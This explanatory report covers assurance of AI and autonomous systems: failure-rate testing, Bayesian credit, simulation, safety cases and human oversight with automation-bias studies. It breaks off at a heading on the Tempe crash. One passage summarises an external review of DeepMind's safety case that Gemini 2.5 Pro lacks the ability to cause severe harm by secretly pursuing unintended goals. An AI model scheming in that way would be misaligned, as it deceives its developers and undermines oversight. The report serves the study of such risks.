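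The injury figures give some grounds for optimism. Waymo's rates imply roughly three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 at the human benchmark rate. Deaths have very probably fallen too. But a very rare flaw that is usually fatal when it occurs would barely affect the injury counts.

A large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. If a fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the national rate, there would be a better than four in five chance of proving it safer within about 580 million miles. Proving a 20 per cent improvement would take billions of miles.

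### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have reviewed the design, tested the parts or used an earlier version for years. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results. But hardly anyone can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, and a careless choice can determine the conclusion without anyone noticing.

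In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to make only one or two statements that the evidence supports. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits those statements.

Take the emergency stop on a shuttle bus, with a target of at most one failure in 1,000 uses. Suppose the design evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000. The least favourable reading puts that whole 90 per cent at exactly one in 10,000, and the other 10 per cent just above one in 1,000, where the stop misses its target but is hardest to catch. The team then tests it 830 times without a failure:

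| Possible failure rate | Belief before | Chance of 830 clean tests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.436 | 0.044 |

The assessor can now be about 95 per cent sure that the stop meets its target (0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044) ≈ 0.95). Under the rule of three, the team would have needed 3,000 tests. If the assessor had been only 80 per cent sure at the start, the team would have needed about 1,730 tests, and at 50 per cent about 3,270, which is more than under the rule of three. The saving therefore depends on how well the earlier evidence supports the starting belief, and an examiner should spend most of the time checking that support.

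*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the method to automated vehicles and finds that it can give enough confidence when the target is not extreme. For the lowest rates, the other evidence would have to justify a very strong belief before testing, as Littlewood and Strigini argued. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that machine learning makes testing in real use more important because it rules out most established ways to gain assurance.

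### Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulator can produce situations that a fleet would meet once in many years. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo had not yet driven enough miles to get this kind of evidence about deaths from the road.

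How much simulated testing counts as evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is. A team can check this by repeating real drives or test-track runs in the simulator and comparing the results, such as when the car first detected a pedestrian and how far it took to stop. The check is stronger if the people running the simulation predict the result before they see the real one, because they could otherwise adjust the simulator until it agreed. The check should also include runs in which the real car did badly. A simulator that matches reality on dry roads may still be wrong about spray and low sun.

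Simulation also lets testers look for failures on purpose. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. Testers can simulate 10,000 such cases with varying speeds and distances. If the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them, the estimate is one such collision per 50 million miles, obtained with a tiny fraction of the driving that road testing would need. But the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of these cases. If pedestrians step out twice as often, the collision rate doubles as well. The estimate also leaves out every situation that nobody thought to simulate.

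A hospital can do the same without a simulator by collecting the scans the tool is most likely to misread, such as those with thin bleeds or patients who moved during the scan. A miss on one of these shows the hospital where the tool is weak. But the hospital cannot apply the rule of three to this collection, because it chose the cases for their difficulty.

### Backup systems that fail together

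Calculations that combine redundant parts, each with a failure rate high enough to measure by testing, can give a very low failure rate for the whole system, but they assume that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of that assumption, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments by other researchers had similar results.

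This is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose two tools for detecting bleeds each miss 1 per cent of the easy bleeds, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 46 per cent of the hard ones. Each tool then misses 5.5 per cent overall. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, both tools will miss the same 2.1 per cent or so of all bleeds. Multiplying 5.5 per cent by itself gives 0.3 per cent, about a seventh of the correct figure. Adding the second tool still more than halves the misses, so it may be worth buying.

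Testing cannot easily show that two systems are independent either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than they would be if the systems were independent, and testers would still probably see none in 100 years. A backup that works differently, such as the one-hour timer for unread scans, is safer.

### Shadow deployment

Before a hospital relies on a tool, it can use shadow deployment, which means running the tool on live cases and recording its outputs without using them. The overnight bleed tool would receive every scan as it arrives, and radiologists would work as before without seeing its flags. The hospital would then compare the flags with the radiologists' findings. A second expert would review every disagreement and a sample of the cases where neither reported a bleed, since both may have missed the same one.

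The cases in a trial like this come from real use, which removes the biggest doubt about most test sets. The trial also reveals problems with the hospital's own systems, such as scans that arrive with slices missing or results that take twenty minutes. But it is slow. The hospital would see about 150 bleeds in three months, and even if the AI caught all of them, that would only show a miss rate below 2 per cent.

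The hospital must also decide beforehand who reviews disagreements and how soon. If the tool flags a bleed that the radiologist missed and nobody reads the flag for three months, the hospital will find the delay very hard to defend.

During a shadow period, every payment that the model would have held goes through as usual, so a bank also learns later which ones were fraud. Once the model is live and stops payments, the bank no longer gets some of that information.

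Shadow trials are weaker evidence for vehicles. A computer can record what it would have done while a person drives, but if it would have braked earlier, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Shadow trials in hospitals are also limited, because they don't show how staff behave once they see the tool's flags. That requires a separate test of staff and tool together.

### Where good results mislead

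Testing a model on cases it has already learned from makes it look more reliable than it is. If a developer splits scans at random, one scan of a patient can end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the model may rely more on the patient's skull than on the blood. Developers should split scans by patient, and banks should split payments by date, because one fraud ring can make hundreds of similar payments. A developer who tries fifty versions on the same test set and keeps the best has in effect trained on it. A hospital can protect itself by testing on scans it made after the provider finished the model.

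A test set can also have the wrong mix of positive and negative cases. A tool might catch 94.5 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flag 5 per cent of healthy scans. If half the scans in the benchmark show a bleed, 95 per cent of the tool's flags will be right. If only one scan in 20 shows a bleed, as might be the case in an emergency department, only half the flags will be right with the same error rates, and staff may soon stop hurrying when they see one.

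An average can hide poor performance in some conditions. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo's own injury figures show a 96 per cent reduction for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent for front-to-rear collisions. Subgroup results should include the number of cases, because small samples give weak evidence. For example, a tool that missed none of 40 bleeds in patients over 90 could still be missing 7 per cent of such bleeds.

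The last mistake is to carry evidence over to a changed model. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few miles. This is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it cannot show that the next release is safe, and Waymo assesses each new release separately. Even if the model stays the same, its performance can drift as patients or scanners change.

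If the provider explains what changed in an update, a hospital can use the old version's record to form an initial estimate of the new version's reliability. It can then run both versions on the same recent scans and have a radiologist review every scan on which they differ. For a small update, there may be only a few dozen, which a radiologist could review in an afternoon.

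## Writing and challenging the safety case

A safety case is an explanation of why a system is acceptably safe in a particular place, such as a street or hospital ward. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. If a team has tested its system on 3,000 cases without a failure, someone still has to explain why that result makes the system acceptably safe on that street or ward.

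*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people support conclusions they cannot prove. Suppose a bus company claims that its brakes work and offers last week's brake test as evidence. The test supports the claim only if nothing has happened to the brakes since. A reader who can see the reasoning can spot that gap and ask about it.

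Safety cases came into use after industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Nuclear, rail and defence engineers now write them routinely, and the UN's rules for automated driving and the NHS's clinical safety standards require them.

### A fragment for a driverless shuttle

Authors usually start with one broad claim and split it until evidence can support each part directly. Hawkins does this for an insulin pump. He first defines "adequately safe" and "routine use", then makes a separate claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

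For a shuttle bus, one of the hazards is hitting a pedestrian. The top claim of this fragment is that, within its operational design domain (four named streets, 30 km/h, daylight and no snow), the shuttle detects people in its lane early enough to stop, with at most one miss in 1,000. It has four sub-claims, shown here with invented figures:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirement: detecting a person 25 metres away leaves enough room to stop | In 60 braking tests with a full shuttle on a wet road, the longest stop took 19 metres, including the computer's reaction time |
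| Data: the training and test images represent the people on these streets | Counts of children, wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, next to the same counts from a week of street video; a second team's check of 2,000 labels |
| Model: it misses at most one person in 1,000 at 25 metres | No misses among 3,000 different people, in images that played no part in training |
| Deployment: the model works as well on the shuttle as on the test computer | Track tests with dummies; timing records from 200 hours of driving |

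The top claim needs all four. It also depends on an unwritten assumption that people come into view at least 25 metres away. A child can step out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead, and even a perfect model would then detect her too late. Once somebody states the assumption, the team can address it. For example, the shuttle could slow to 15 km/h beside parked vehicles, because at that speed it can stop in about six metres.

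A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that the 3,000 people were all photographed around midday in summer. Daylight also includes low winter sun, which can shine straight into the camera. Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge, because it shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, without showing that the claim is false. If the team then photographs 400 people in low sun and the model misses 12 of them, that result is a rebuttal, meaning evidence that the claim is false.

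The company could keep the shuttle in the depot whenever the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, but in London this would cancel nearly every trip in late December. Instead, it fits a radar that brakes for anything solid in the lane, whatever the camera detects. The team tests the radar 300 times on the kinds of people the camera missed, and the radar detects them every time. By the rule of three, the radar misses at most about one in 100 such people. Even if the camera missed 5 per cent of people in low sun, both would miss only about one in 2,000, which meets the target.

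The radar creates a new hazard because braking hard for a metal drain cover can throw a standing passenger to the floor. The team adds this to the hazard list and starts that branch of the argument again. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) advise safety case writers to keep resolved defeaters in the file, because the next evaluator may well have the same doubt.

### What a learned component adds

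Three of the four sub-claims, on data, model and deployment, need evidence of a kind that conventional software does not. The best-known method for producing it is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. In one example, it must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 metres away.
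2. Requirements. The team translates this into something it can measure in a model. The model draws a box around each pedestrian, and the box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would fit.
3. Data. The team states what the data must contain and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning. Developers train the model and check it on the internal test set.
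5. Verification. The team tests the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the full system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these form the safety case for the component.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS without help from its inventors. They built a pedestrian emergency braking system in a driving simulator and published the software and its complete safety case. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence, and the case became large even though the system worked only in a very narrow set of conditions. They found that simulated images are particularly weak as examples of scenes without a pedestrian. They also concluded that the whole team has to agree on the formula for picking the best of several trained models, because it involves trade-offs, for instance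 between missed pedestrians and needless braking.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples before release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers an entire vehicle that drives without human supervision. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case that includes the sensors, software, maintenance, other road users and the vehicle's years in service. It lists many topics that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of test miles. A company can therefore follow UL 4600 and still choose a poor target, so a reviewer has to judge the target too.

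*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, is broader still, treating safety together with privacy and equity and including the social setting as well as the technology. This seems sensible for a hospital, where poor results for one group of patients involve both fairness and safety.

### What engineers of aircraft and reactors would ask

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, describe how engineers develop a system such as an autopilot in eight steps. They describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, and write safety requirements. They check that these requirements deal with every hazard before they specify, build and verify the system. The last step is to write an overall assurance case.

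According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident with a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements; the problems were in the requirements themselves. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its designers failed to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages perfectly and still miss a hazard that those requirements omit, such as a child behind a van.

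Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that testing a model from the outside can give much confidence, because nobody understands in detail how it works. They prefer to surround it with guards, which are simple, well-assured components that check its behaviour. The shuttle's radar, which can easily check that the lane is clear, is a modest example. Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, so they are less suited to brain scans, where no simple device can check that a scan shows no blood.

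Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by the UK's nuclear regulator, examines whether AI can be justified where nuclear material is involved. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. For all but the simplest applications, Adelard considers the lack of a full specification and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology.

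British nuclear sites have to justify computer-based systems by showing that the developers worked to a high standard and by having someone independent assess the result. AI weakens both justifications, because good practice in training models is still changing quickly and an independent assessor can do little with a trained model except test it. Even then, results from one image may not carry over to a slightly different one.

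Adelard nevertheless does not rule out AI. Operating companies must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and AI may remove more risk than it adds. For example, a robot that sometimes takes a wrong turn may still be better than sending a worker into a highly radioactive room. The remaining risk must also be tolerable in itself. AI may be easier to justify in design and maintenance, where staff have time to check its output before they use it.

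A hospital could reason the same way about a tool that misses one bleed in 18, but it should compare the tool with the best arrangement it could reasonably afford, because almost any tool looks good compared with a night shift when nobody reads scans.

### Nimrod and the safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

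Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He recalled them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The RAF had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that killed the crew. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

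The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. A safety case encourages this bias because the people writing one start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for support.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks bias is a reason not to regulate by safety case. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she wrote that bias had made most of the published safety cases she had seen incorrect, and that it affects reviewers too. She expects better results from detailed rules based on past accidents. Her argument is strong for aircraft, which have a long accident record, but weaker for new uses of AI.

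Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous however it is regulated, and dangerous industries are more likely to adopt safety cases, so their accident rates are weak evidence of whether safety cases help.

Haddon-Cave reached a different conclusion from Leveson. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, and give operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. Not every industry has followed his advice on length. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and Hazards Forum's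 *Risk regulation and innovation* notes that very few of the workers they protect will read one.

### Three remedies for bias

One remedy is independent challenge, which works better if it starts early. Under Hawkins' method, each time authors split a claim, they look for reasons it might be false, while they can still change the design. Independent reviewers examine the case later, possibly several times. Reviewers have biases too, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also writing a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Writing one makes it much harder to accept the safety case uncritically.

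The second remedy is to record defeaters explicitly. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people writing the safety case to refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk before they call the case finished. This would prevent the shuttle team from quietly dropping the question about winter sun.

The third is to state confidence separately from the claim. "The model misses at most one person in 1,000" is a claim about the shuttle, while "we are 95 per cent sure" describes how far the team trusts its assessment. If the team merges the two into "very safe", readers can't tell whether it has strong evidence of a modest result or weak evidence of an excellent one. Hawkins likewise separates arguments about the hazard, such as how the radar stops the shuttle, from arguments about the evidence, such as whether the testers were competent. Safety cases that mix them tend to ramble, and readers lose track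 of how the system controls the danger.

### Whether the remedies work

Hardly anyone has measured whether safety cases improve safety. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work in the field, called the evidence base "poor". They found mostly interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. A proper comparison would require a company to assure the same system twice, and few managers would pay for that. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too.

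A recent trial of independent challenge is somewhat encouraging. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a safety case Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case's top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns, to avoid adopting the others' views. They then worked out their own routes by which the model could cause harm, looked for defeaters in every step and wrote three counter-cases.

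The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear which staff would use the model, and for what. They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One of their examples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which involved no secrecy but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other example, a trading firm that lost over $460 million through a software error in 2012, is less convincing because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

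The trial shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a published safety case in about four person-months. It does not show how much the method helped, because no second team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers judged the value of their own work, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, is a co-inventor of the method. The reviewers also did not show that the review changed a decision or prevented harm.

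The trial gives less support for formal measures of confidence. Two reviewers assessed how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more closely, but Barrett and colleagues report that its outputs "were not directly useful".

A company can test its own reviewers more cheaply by planting ten known faults in a copy of an old safety case, such as a test run on the wrong software version or a missing hazard, and counting how many they find. If they find only three, their approval of the next case should give the company little confidence.

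### Questions for any safety case

1. Which decision does the case support, and for which version, place and conditions?
2. What harm does the top claim cover, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable?
3. Which hazards did the authors leave to another document, and does that document exist?
4. How likely would each test result have been if the claim were false?
5. What has to stay the same between the test and real use, and who checked that it does?
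6. Which doubts are still open, and who accepted them by name?
7. Which part is the weakest? (The reviewer should answer this before reading the authors' own view.)
8. Can somebody who operates or maintains the system explain its worst hazard without opening the document?
9. What did the team change in the design because of something it found while writing the case?
10. What event would make the case invalid, and who would notice it first?

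## Designing the overseer's job and measuring whether it works

A safety case often includes the claim that a person will catch the system's mistakes, and this claim needs evidence like any other. A hospital that relies on its duty radiologist to correct the overnight bleed-detection tool should know how many of the tool's errors she catches and how often she overrules it when it is right.

### What Article 14 requires

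Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main European rule on human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
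3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Planning what happens after an overseer stops the system takes more thought than it seems to. A shuttle bus can usually pull over, but if a bank analyst stops the model that holds suspicious payments, someone must already have decided whether the waiting payments go through or stay frozen, and either choice can hurt customers.

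Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. For example, a provider might supply a stop button and leave the hospital to assign someone who has time to use it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It specifies how many overseers are needed only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

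The second item is the weakest, because a radiologist can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Who watches what

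Article 14 leaves the overseer's job mostly undefined. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for defining it, and one of its examples is a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans.

Work that uses AI under human oversight can be divided into a task layer and an oversight layer. In a hospital that uses an AI tool to read scans, the task layer consists of the tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's procedures for reading scans. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch that work and can change it, together with their software, their instructions and the time they have for the job. The duty radiologist can belong to both layers. She is doing the task when she reads a scan, and she is overseeing it when she overrules a flag and reports that the tool keeps making the same mistake.

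Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of oversight. For the overnight tool, they might look like this:

| Oversight | Who does it | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Duty radiologist | One patient's scan and its flag | Overrule the tool before the patient comes to harm |
| Systemic | Clinical safety officer | Several months of errors, by scanner and patient age | Ask the provider to retrain the model, or change the staffing |
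| Compliance | Governance committee | Complaints, audit records and legal duties | Require changes, or restrict the tool to certain patients |

A radiologist on a single night shift would probably not notice that the tool misses more bleeds in patients over 80. The safety officer might notice after three months, but that would be too late to help a patient scanned that night.

Oversight can have three aims, each harder than the last. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. This works only if she already knows what is going on. The second is error detection, where she has to notice a wrong output that came with no warning. The third is synergy, where she corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

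A deployer should write down which aim it has chosen for the overseer, since each aim requires different equipment. The remote supervisor of a shuttle needs an alarm, a live picture of the road and enough time to understand it. A payment analyst who has to detect errors needs information that did not come from the model, such as the customer's history or a phone number to call.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can fail because the overseer lacks the right information, does not notice it, or misreads it. Intervention fails if she lacks the skill or authority to act, or if no useful action is possible in the time left. These causes make a good checklist. For example, an analyst whose screen shows only a score and two buttons lacks the right information, and more training would not help.

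The researchers turned the framework into a form and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Completing the form for hiring showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Identifying that risk on paper is useful, but nobody has yet measured whether hospitals or companies that use the form catch more errors.

### When an overseer makes things worse

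Suppose a bank's model decides which of 10,000 payments to hold, and 2 per cent of its decisions are wrong. An analyst checks every one. Two numbers determine whether she helps: her catch rate and her rate of false overrides, in which she replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Suppose she wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions:

| Overseer | Model errors left | False overrides | Wrong decisions in total |
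|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 60 per cent | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Catches 40 per cent | 120 | 98 | 218 |

At a 60 per cent catch rate she removes 120 errors and adds 98, for a net gain of 22. At 40 per cent, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her. If e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate, she reduces the number of errors only when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

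With these figures, she has to catch at least 49 per cent.

A more accurate model makes it harder for the analyst to improve on its decisions. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the model makes only 50 errors, but an analyst with the same habits still makes about 100 false overrides. Even if she caught every error, the bank would end up with twice as many wrong decisions as the model makes alone.

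An error count gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally bad. At a 40 per cent catch rate, the analyst corrects 80 errors and creates 98. If the 80 are mostly large frauds and the 98 are mostly small payments that arrive a day late, the bank should keep her. A hospital would likewise accept quite a few unnecessary second looks to find one bleed in time.

Reviewing 10,000 payments at 30 seconds each takes her about 83 hours. In the better case, that is nearly four hours for each one-error reduction in the total. Suppose she instead reviews only the 1,000 payments that the model's own scores mark as doubtful, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. If she spends two minutes on each payment, catches 80 per cent of the errors among them and still wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions, the work takes 33 hours and leaves 113 wrong decisions. Of these, 80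 are among the 9,000 payments that nobody reviews. The bank would need to check a random sample of those payments to learn whether the number of errors there grew.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

In practice, even experts may catch few of an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

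Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for more than half of those mammograms.

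*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were reacting to a simulated product. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from the help that people got from the right ones.

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial tool and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with the tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39 per cent (five or six) with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images when using the tool.

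When the tool marked something harmless, however, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent before. Perhaps experts find it easier to dismiss a bad mark than to search an image that has none. But both changes could also have occurred because readers had become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round, so the tool may not account for the whole drop. The set was also small and had a far higher share of AI errors than ordinary screening. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, adds that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers therefore want providers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks.

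For the overnight bleed tool, this suggests that unflagged scans deserve the most attention in any test of the overseer.

People make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice, so agreeing with a wrong AI is not always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random.

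When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 56 per cent of the time. Doctors who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 39 per cent of the time. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Without the second group, the researchers might have blamed the assistant for all 56 per cent. Across all cases, doctors named the right diagnosis among their top three 75 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62 per cent without it. This comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the doctors without it could not look anything up. The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

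### What reduces the bias

Training people about AI is not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Physicians who received answers with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received answers without added errors.

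Another remedy is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 36 per cent of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 34 per cent of cases. Forming an opinion first made almost no difference, although the researchers still recommend it.

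Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI's output, seemed to work better. With them, both figures fell to about 17 or 18 per cent. But the round with heatmaps always came last and used the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by contrast, showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

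The best evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026. The trial used six cases and 72 physicians who had AI training. In three of the cases, ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on the average rating that three other language models gave the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial cannot separate the effect of one from the other. The lights may also be wrong on hard cases, where all three models could misjudge the advice.

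### Whether people and AI do better together

Even if an overseer avoids most of these traps, the human and the AI together may still do worse than one of them would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. Combinations tended to gain when the humans were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. This makes sense, because people who are worse than a machine at a task are often also bad at judging which of its answers are wrong.

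Most of those experiments predate the current generation of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's update on generative AI, covers 420 papers and uses AI agents for nearly all of the searching and data extraction. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

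The first average is somewhat encouraging for a hospital where radiologists read scans without help, but the second matters more to a bank that wants to have an analyst oversee a model that could otherwise run alone.

Doctors show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. One suggested cause is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, which leads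 them to override correct advice. Doctors can therefore trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

Several of these results come from outdated models. The physicians in the 2024 trial used GPT-4, Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant ran on GPT-4o, and even ChatGPT-5.1 is no longer current. The accuracy figures for these models are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy today. The experiments with planted errors are probably less dated, because the researchers chose the errors and measured how people responded. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did not depend on the quality of any model. If anything, stronger models make it harder to justify an overseer by the number of errors alone, because there are fewer for her to catch.

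### The crash in Tempe

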